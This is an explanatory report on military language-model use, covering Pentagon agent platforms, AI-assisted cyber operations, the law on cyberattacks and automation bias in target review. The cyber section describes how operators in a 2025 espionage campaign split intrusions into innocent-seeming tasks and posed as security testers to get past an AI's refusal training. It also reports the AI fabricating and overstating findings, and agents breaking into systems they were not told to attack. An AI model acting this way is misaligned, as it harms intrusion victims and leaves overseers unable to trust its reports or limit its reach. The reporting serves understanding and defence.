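Most military use of language models is more mundane. In December 2025 Google became the first company to offer a chatbot through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for more than three million military and civilian staff (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). It is for unclassified work, unlike the language model inside Maven. According to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, the platform grew by that much in six months, and one use a Pentagon official mentioned was writing a job description.

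In March 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents without writing code. Agents are assistants that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using them for after-action reports and financial data, but also advertises help with everything "from logistics to strategy". Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and used them 1.1 million times, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. That is about 11 uses per agent, so many were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped.

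A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) presented the agents partly as a way to address a staff shortage, after a resignation programme in which the department "lost some really, really good people". Such losses could be a particular problem for planning, because the brigade at Fort Polk relied on experienced section chiefs to catch the invented details.

A separate effort to develop agents for war planning includes the Pentagon's Agent Network and the Air Force's Transformational Model, the planning framework behind the DASH trials. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force wants software to write reports, recommendations and first drafts of plans, as a staff officer would, but not to order the use of lethal force.

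Most public information about China's work in this area comes from research papers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The researchers did not say in their paper whether any unit had used it. Earlier that year, the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that researchers at a Chinese military college had built for computer war games and kept in the laboratory. MilChat, another research system, runs on Alibaba's open model Qwen and answers questions about enemy equipment without an internet connection.

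In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the 6,000 solutions in the American trial, the figure measures output but not how many of the assessments were right.

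## Cyber operations

Cyber operations use computers to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's computers, or to defend against such intrusions. A language model can enter the commands for these operations itself, whereas a battle plan it drafts still needs soldiers to carry it out. Armed forces, intelligence services and criminals use much the same techniques and often the same tools, so a victim can rarely tell from the intrusion alone who was behind it or why.

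### The stages of an operation

Intruders begin with reconnaissance, listing the computers that an organisation exposes to the internet, and then look for a flaw in one of them. They use the flaw to get in, move from that computer to more valuable ones, and finally copy data or cause an effect. AI agents can now help both sides at every stage:

| Stage | Attacker's agent | Defender's agent |
|---|---|---|
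| Reconnaissance | Lists exposed systems at many organisations at once | Finds the same systems first, including forgotten ones |
| Finding a flaw | Searches code and settings for weaknesses | Searches for the same weaknesses and drafts repairs |
| Gaining access | Tries a flaw or a stolen password and adjusts after each failure | Flags unusual logins and blocks the account |
| Moving through the network | Works out which systems a stolen account opens | Notices an account behaving oddly and isolates the machine |
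| Taking data or causing an effect | Sorts stolen files by value, or disables a system | Cuts the connection and helps restore the system |

The search for software flaws has changed most visibly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that this was where AI would probably matter most by 2027. In October 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test contained no deliberately planted flaws.

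Attackers and defenders can run the same search for flaws, but an attacker needs only one that still works. A defender has to repair all the serious ones, on every machine, without breaking anything people depend on.

### Espionage, disruption and damage

Espionage copies information and leaves the victim's systems running. Disruption stops a service, as when Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023 and cut off about 24 million customers. Physical damage is rarer. The best-known case is Stuxnet, software that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel.

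Espionage and military cyber operations differ in the harm they can cause and in who can approve them. In the United States, intelligence law governs espionage, while military cyber operations come under the Secretary of Defense. A 2012 presidential directive, which the Guardian published after a leak, required the president's approval for operations likely to cause deaths or serious damage to property. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a memorandum that lets the president delegate time-sensitive military operations to the Secretary. The memorandum is classified, so outsiders do not know exactly which effects still need the president's approval.

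The early stages look nearly the same in all three cases. An intruder who has entered a power company's network to read its files may also be able to switch off a substation. A single new instruction could switch an AI agent already inside the network from spying to sabotage. Approval to spy therefore has to exclude sabotage explicitly, and the agent's permissions have to enforce the exclusion.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

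In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected intruders using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and, over ten days, banned the accounts and notified victims.

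The operators had built a control program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told the model they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. These methods got around Claude's training to refuse harmful work, and they worked for long enough to let the operators launch the campaign.

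Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People made the decisions at four points:

- They chose the organisations to target.
- They approved the move from reconnaissance to an actual break-in.
- They authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network.
- They decided which data to take and keep.

The operator made these decisions quickly. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Human review took about 3 to 6% as long as the AI's work. In the database example, the review came after the intrusion, when Claude had already extracted password data, created an account for getting back in and downloaded the results. The operator could still choose what to keep.

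Claude also overstated its findings, invented some data, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its output, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password delays a spy by a few minutes, but an armed force could harm civilians if it disabled a system that an agent had wrongly identified as military.

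Outside specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such studies dubious and accused their promoters of wanting to regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had said that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says that it made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

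The doubts about capability have become hard to defend, since by late 2026 governments were dealing with many attacks by agents of this kind. Other objections still stand. The report gives no evidence for the attribution to China and describes only in general terms how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%, and the company sells its models for cyber defence. However, Anthropic disclosed the low number of successes and the model's fabrications, which a company trying to exaggerate might have left out.

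### State-linked and criminal attacks

Russia's military intelligence service appears to have used a language model in a simpler way. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that, once on a victim's machine, used an online model to write its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to one of the service's hacking groups.

By autumn 2026, anyone could download software that ran most of an intrusion. The best-known example is ARTEX, an open-source framework for authorised security tests. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and it was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Its hosting site removed it on October 8. A later count found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the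 removal, though some belonged to researchers and testers (ThreatRoundup, *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*, 2026).

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that AI agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their noisiness made them easy to detect. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

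Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts saw a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. The two findings are compatible, because the attacks the NCSC described in late November relied on old weaknesses.

On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration requires for AI.) The bureau says the campaigns had begun by October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. It says the AI agents rapidly combine several minor configuration errors to take control of a system. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted. CISA, the US civilian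 cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Nobody can count these cases as military operations without knowing who the attackers are. The cases show what armed forces now have to defend against, but they show very little about how foreign armed forces use AI.

### What US commands say they use

US Cyber Command, which conducts operations in foreign networks and defends the military's own, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. According to budget documents quoted in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), the money is needed to respond faster than human operators can alone. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, spoke to Axios in April for *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).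 His job covered both attack and defence, and he wanted operators to be able to switch models, even to a Chinese open one. He said the command was testing different levels of human oversight but would never release a "human-out-of-the-loop tool".

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen people, to train AI agents for jobs that soldiers already do, such as network analyst and data engineer. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents practise in an isolated test environment before they work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's leader, said in October that none of the agents had strayed so far and that his staff would loosen the restrictions over time. The command also has 17 "agentic mission elements" and a team of agents that plays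 the attacker, AFCEA reports. Some of its other AI tools only find threats in network data and leave the response to soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*.

Eubank said that US Army Cyber Command uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack networks, and that all the work has a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a board decides which tasks agents may later do unsupervised, and that each team of agents checked in with people daily. "In the loop" is accurate if people approve every step that matters, but if the daily meeting is the main check, the arrangement is closer to a human on the loop. Agents can do a lot of work between daily meetings. Eubank gave the example of an agent that took two days to do work that had taken a support officer six months.

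The same command has more ambitious plans for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that navigate enemy networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. Operators would set triggers for what and where to attack. According to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026), the agents would then copy themselves to nearby devices, report back as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards. A public web page says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight".

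*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites public records showing that the Army chose one of 65 proposals on October 8, and that slides from June planned a prototype for about November 23. The contract had not yet been awarded in October, so the prototype date looks optimistic, and it was not clear then whether a working tool existed. Eubank was describing what his agents do now, so it is unclear how ECHOTRIBBLE would operate if the Army fielded it.

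### Approving an operation, a target or an action

Suppose a commander wants to keep missile trucks in their depot by disabling the computer that schedules them. The depot shares a contractor's network with a water company. Officers could control an AI agent in three ways:

- **By operation:** the commander approves the aim, and the agent finds its own route. It may go through the water company and disable an alarm on the way.
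- **By target:** a person approves each system before the agent enters or alters it. The water company would come up for a decision, provided the agent identified it correctly.
- **By action:** a person approves every command. At two commands a second, a pace the 2025 campaign reached, that means 7,200 approvals an hour. Anyone who kept up would not be reading them.

The intruders of 2025 approved both targets and stages of the operation. An armed force could do the same and add limits that the agent cannot change, such as a time at which it stops and a list of permitted networks that separate software enforces.

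Operators need contact with the agent to supervise it during the operation. ECHOTRIBBLE is supposed to work in networks with no outside connection, where an order to stop might never arrive. Control would then depend on the triggers that operators set beforehand, as it does with an autonomous weapon.

Malware has often spread beyond its target without any AI. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but did little harm to most of them, because its makers designed it to act only on particular industrial equipment. NotPetya, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, had no such restriction. In June 2017 it spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

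Both programs followed fixed rules, so their makers could have tested how they would spread. An agent that finds ways around obstacles is harder to test. Markovic notes that during 2026, agents that had not been told to attack anything broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Other experts warned that an agent could pass through the systems of a water utility or a small business on its way to the target.

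Novotny told Axios that existing military rules already deal with hospitals and schools, and that the command tests whether a model does what its operators say it does. This is a reasonable answer for sites that planners know about, but a weaker one if the agent reaches a hospital through a supplier that nobody has listed.

### How the loss of a service can kill

Patients can die because of a computer failure even if all the hospital's equipment is intact. In June 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, which analyses blood for several London hospitals. A year later the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death.

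Power cuts endanger people who use ventilators or dialysis machines at home, and hospital patients once the generators run out of fuel. They can also stop the pumps that supply clean water. The attack on Kyivstar silenced air-raid sirens in some towns near Kyiv, at a time when Russia was firing missiles at the region. An AI agent inside a network may be able to identify which server controls the pumps, but probably not how much diesel a hospital has left, so somebody has to find that out before approving the operation.

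### Why defenders are under more pressure to delegate

Attackers can usually choose their own pace. The 2025 group lost only a little time waiting for its operators' approval. Defenders may have only seconds before an intruder with a stolen password reaches something valuable. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automatically revoke compromised passwords and isolate affected machines, and have people review these actions afterwards.

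The bureau's advice is stricter for AI tools that read outside material such as emails and invoices, because attackers can hide instructions in it. The bureau recommends that a person approve any payment or settings change such a tool attempts. Disconnecting a machine is usually easy to reverse, so it is better suited to automation.

The US Army's Project Griffin also aims to build agents that read the output of network sensors and "automatically execute defensive actions", because analysts cannot respond fast enough, according to DefenseScoop. After a war game with 14 technology companies, officials were considering a "risk continuum", a policy that might give defensive agents more freedom in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. In August, Army cyber chief Eubank had still insisted that people made all decisions about risk,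 according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

Defenders may need to delegate more, but their software may not be ready. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that defenders cannot use AI as attackers can. He quotes a maxim that an attacker's problems are technical and a defender's are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a machine can try another one. If a hospital's defensive agent wrongly isolates the server that holds patient records, it disrupts the hospital as an attack would. Futurescot reports that the NCSC foresees "blue" agents that contain breaches in real time, but according to Martin, Chismon has warned that ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on.

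A defender's authority normally ends at the edge of its own network. An AI agent that pursued intruders into a hijacked server abroad would be conducting an offensive operation and would need approval for it.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

In the law of armed conflict, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". News reports use the word more loosely, calling almost any intrusion a cyberattack. Copying files, for example, is not an attack under the Protocol's definition. The definition matters because most of the detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to attacks. "Armed attack" is a separate term in the UN Charter for an act serious enough to give a state the right to defend itself by force.

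Lawyers broadly agree that the violence can lie in the consequences. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers for a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, counts a cyber operation as an attack if people can reasonably expect it to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Cutting a hospital's power would qualify if deaths were foreseeable, even if no equipment broke. The dispute concerns operations that stop something from working without physical harm. Applied to the wiping of Kyivstar's servers, the main positions give different answers:

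| Position | Does loss of function count as damage? | Was wiping the servers an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (2020) | No | Only if the hackers could expect physical harm, for instance because sirens failed |
| Majority of the Tallinn experts (2017) | Yes, if repair requires new physical parts; some would include reinstalling software or data | Depends on the repairs |
| France (2019) | Yes, even if the loss is temporary | Yes |
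| International Committee of the Red Cross | Yes, if the operation is designed to disable a computer or network | Yes |

Supporters of the narrow reading point to the word "violence" and note that armies have long jammed enemy radio without treating it as an attack. They can also argue that a strict rule might push commanders towards bombs when a reversible cyber operation would do. The Red Cross replies that a civilian power grid that has stopped working is useless to the people who need it, even if its equipment is undamaged. Under the narrow reading, a force could shut down many civilian services without applying the rules on attacks. The Red Cross's argument seems stronger for long outages of essential services, and the case for the narrow reading seems stronger for brief interruptions. The US Defense Department's law of war manual lists a short, minor disruption of internet service among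 operations that would not be attacks.

Some protections apply even to cyber operations below the threshold of an attack. Armed forces must respect and protect medical services in all their operations. The Protocol also forbids them to "render useless" drinking water installations in order to deny civilians the water, which rules out switching off a pump for that purpose as well as breaking it.

The Tallinn test, which depends on what people can reasonably expect, is harder to apply when an agent chooses its own route. The officer who approved the operation against the depot could foresee that trucks would be late. Whether the officer should also have foreseen that a water pump would stop depends on what the force had learned about the agent and the contractor's network before launching the agent.

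## How well people check what a machine recommends

An officer who approves targets from a ranked list is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If the list includes a warehouse, she has to understand why the software listed it, for instance because it linked long trucks seen there to an intercepted call. She also needs evidence that did not come from the software, such as an informant's report, and enough time to read it. She must be free to reject the target without a superior demanding to know why the day's total of approved targets is down.

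People who want stronger human control ask for much the same things. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan lists training, time, authority and institutional support. A 2026 letter to Congress, publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for the person approving a strike to have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that without these, the human in the loop may be "ornamental".

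### Time per target and the errors that remain

The average time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. If 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts and receive 1,000 targets, they have 14.4 minutes for each one. If two people must check every target, each of them has 7.2 minutes. The real figure would be lower because people take breaks and urgent targets arrive in bunches.

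Fourteen minutes is enough to compare two images and read a short file, but probably not to find out who lives in a building. At 20 seconds per target, the pace one officer reported for junior targets in Gaza, a single person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours. (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.)

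The number of wrong targets that pass review is the number of targets, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. If 2% of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, 10 wrong targets pass review (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5).

This formula is too optimistic if it uses one catch rate for every kind of error. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong targets come from misread images, which a careful person can spot. The other eight come from an old record that still lists a building as a barracks. If the reviewer checks the software's answer against that same record, the two will agree, and she will catch almost none of the eight. More reviewers or better ones make little difference to these errors:

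| Arrangement | Image errors left (of 12) | Record errors left (of 8) | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches half the image errors | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Two such reviewers, working separately | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| One excellent reviewer who catches 90% | about 1 | 8 | about 9 |
| One ordinary reviewer, plus a new source that exposes half the bad records | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An ordinary reviewer with a mediocre new source of information does nearly as well as an excellent reviewer without one. An outdated record appears to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

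Sources can also agree and be wrong when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were looking at the same ridge with the same expectation, so the gunners' confirmation added less evidence than it seemed to. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

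### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, an officer can approve a crane as a target because the software labelled it a launcher, or overlook a clinic that the software did not mark.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The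 researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that idea, but the differences are small, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. Many participants also had good reason to doubt their first answer, because they got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50%.

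In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which a person could check the advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, about 8% of the cadets followed it (range 4 to 12%), against 18% of the comparison group (range 15 to 21%).

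The 8% covers only cadets who gave up a correct answer, so it does not show that cadets would catch 92% of wrong targets. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change the answer. The study did not count that as automation bias, but in a headquarters the wrong target would still go through. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well under time pressure, they would have ended up with the right answer in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice.

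The task was also easier for them in one respect, because everyone answered before seeing the advice. An analyst using Maven sees the box around the truck first. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much that order could matter. The researchers showed 27 radiologists breast scans together with a category that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading scans differs from identifying aircraft in many ways, so the order may explain only part of the gap between the two studies' results, but the radiologists' results show that professional training alone does not protect people from following wrong advice.

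The cadet study could not measure errors of omission, but an older experiment did. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Although both groups had the gauges in plain view, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while those without an aid missed 3%.

Better software can make people worse at checking it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more checking errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

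Suppose a model's share of wrong targets falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of those errors that reviewers catch drops from 70% to 30%. Of 1,000 recommended targets, 14 wrong ones would get past review, down from 30. The better model is still safer, but reviewers would catch only 6 wrong targets instead of 70, so they would contribute much less to that safety than their presence suggests.

### The Patriot and Aegis accidents

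On the night of March 22 to 23, 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot crew believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Of 11 Patriot launches in the war, two hit allied aircraft, Breaking Defense reports.

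The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile because of its flight path, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The inquiry also found that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

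John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is poorly trained. He nevertheless blames a mix of human and machine failures for the two accidents.

The Navy's Aegis system used similar technology to the Army's Patriot, but under different rules. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the Army's approach to Patriot as a bias towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as a bias towards the human. They conclude that doctrine, training and certification can build over-reliance into an organisation or reduce it. An officer who accepts the machine's classification may therefore not be biased herself, because she may be following orders to accept it unless she can disprove it.

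People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's correct output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat as a case of this the cruiser USS *Vincennes*' shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members, in the middle of a gunfight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code.

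Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), puts more of the blame for both cases on how the military bought and developed the software. He argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, because it came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote it. The *Vincennes* case supports his general point, because the ship's screens did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, and a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings under fire. Calling the crew averse to the algorithm seems too simple, since the computer had the correct answer but the display made it hard to see.

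### Rejecting good advice, and combining two judgements

In the aircraft experiment, the researchers classed about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice as algorithm aversion, and the rate was almost the same for cadets and the public. They conclude that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from accepting wrong advice did not help them avoid rejecting correct advice.

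The 45% figure probably overstates the problem. It is based on 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 types of advice). It therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to change it. The researchers say they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Still, some cadets did reject correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about half of those who were wrong kept their answer after the AI corrected them.

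A reviewer who rejects more recommendations is not always safer. Rejecting a correct target may let a launcher survive to fire on the port, and rejecting a software warning that there are people in a building can get them killed.

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that human and machine together should do better than either alone. This is true for some tasks but not others, and *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example of each. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the AI's results worse.

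A review of 106 experiments found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to outperform either one alone when people were better at the task than the AI, probably because the people could tell when to overrule it. Few of the experiments resembled war, but the results undermine the assumption that adding a reviewer always improves a decision. A military force would have to test analysts alone, software alone and both together on the same targets to know which is best for its own work.

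### Remedies with some test results

A reviewer who judges the evidence before seeing the machine's answer cannot rely on that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to ask for the AI's advice, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them least. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether judging first reduces over-reliance, because everyone in them judged first.

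Having the analyst judge first is also awkward when the software finds the object, because she cannot assess one warehouse among 10,000 buildings before the software points to it. The software could still show her the image without its label and score, then reveal them after she has written down what she sees. That would take longer, so a force might do this only for the targets where a mistake would kill the most people.

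Showing people how uncertain a system is has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not by themselves make their final decisions more accurate. In Horowitz and Kahn's large survey, people told that the AI had "undergone extensive testing" changed their answers more often than people told that testing was still under way, but the difference was under two percentage points. The effect was larger among West Point cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested.

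The researchers see the cadets' response as good calibration, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. But in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label influenced the cadets without helping them judge whether a particular answer was right. The overconfident scores of the Air Force's 2021 targeting model could have had the same effect.

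Training is the remedy the cadet study most directly supports. All cadets learn about military technology and AI, and the gap between them and the public remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, practice scores, and trust in and background knowledge of AI. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training. West Point also selects its students, and the public took the survey in nine countries in 2022, three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One in May 2026 that such training "could be effective" but that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers suggest repeating the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

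Planting errors in reviewers' work would measure how many they catch. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and recording whether screeners notice. A targeting cell could add a few known mistakes to the queue each day, such as a school labelled as a barracks. If reviewers caught 12 out of 40, the commander could estimate that they catch about 30% of errors of that type, though so small a sample would leave the estimate quite uncertain. More frequent errors might also keep reviewers alert, as the experiments on rare objects suggest. The cell would need a reliable way to remove every planted target before anyone could strike it. Airport experience does not show how well this would work with officers reviewing targets.

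### Remedies that remain proposals

Several other plausible ideas are supported by reasoning or past accidents, but researchers have tested them little, if at all, on people who review targets.

The simplest safeguard is to show the age of the data. With a date beside each record, the officer would see that the "barracks" entry is nine years old. It has to be the date when someone last verified the building's use, because software may have updated the file since then without anyone checking. An old date only gives her a reason to doubt the entry, and she still needs someone who can resolve that doubt.

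Requiring a second, independent source addresses errors that reviewers alone cannot catch. The two sources must have different origins, because two databases that copied the same old entry count as one source. New images and informants are scarce, so a strict rule would delay or exclude some lawful targets.

A limit on tempo would fix the review time for each target first, and that would determine how many targets could be approved. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes in total. If two people must each spend 30 minutes on every target, they can review 240 targets a day, and a staff that receives 1,000 must prioritise, add people or wait. The limit makes more sense for buildings that will still be there tomorrow than for a missile about to launch, where commanders will rightly object that the enemy does not wait. Bode cites research showing that automation bias grows under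 pressure and stress, but that research does not establish how many minutes of review are enough.

Logs would record who reviewed each target, for how long, what they saw and what they refused. Logs cannot stop a strike, but they would let outsiders calculate many of the numbers missing from the debate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such logs, along with a named person accountable for each engagement and careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They also want the system to keep a readable record of its reasoning. That record is useful only if it reflects how the system reached its answer. Marijan wants records that independent reviewers can use. Such records are needed. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is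 Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that analysts who defer to software for years may lose the ability to assess a target by themselves. New officers might never acquire it. Regular exercises without the software could preserve the skill and would show whether it was declining.

NATO's research organisation, the STO, has tried to bring such measures together in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), a report by a human factors research group that it released in January 2026. The report treats meaningful human control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, which needs attention from design to retirement. Its 17 possible methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO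 report on human control in military AI*. A "bowtie" model shows how methods at different levels, from a single operator and machine up to society, affect one another, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

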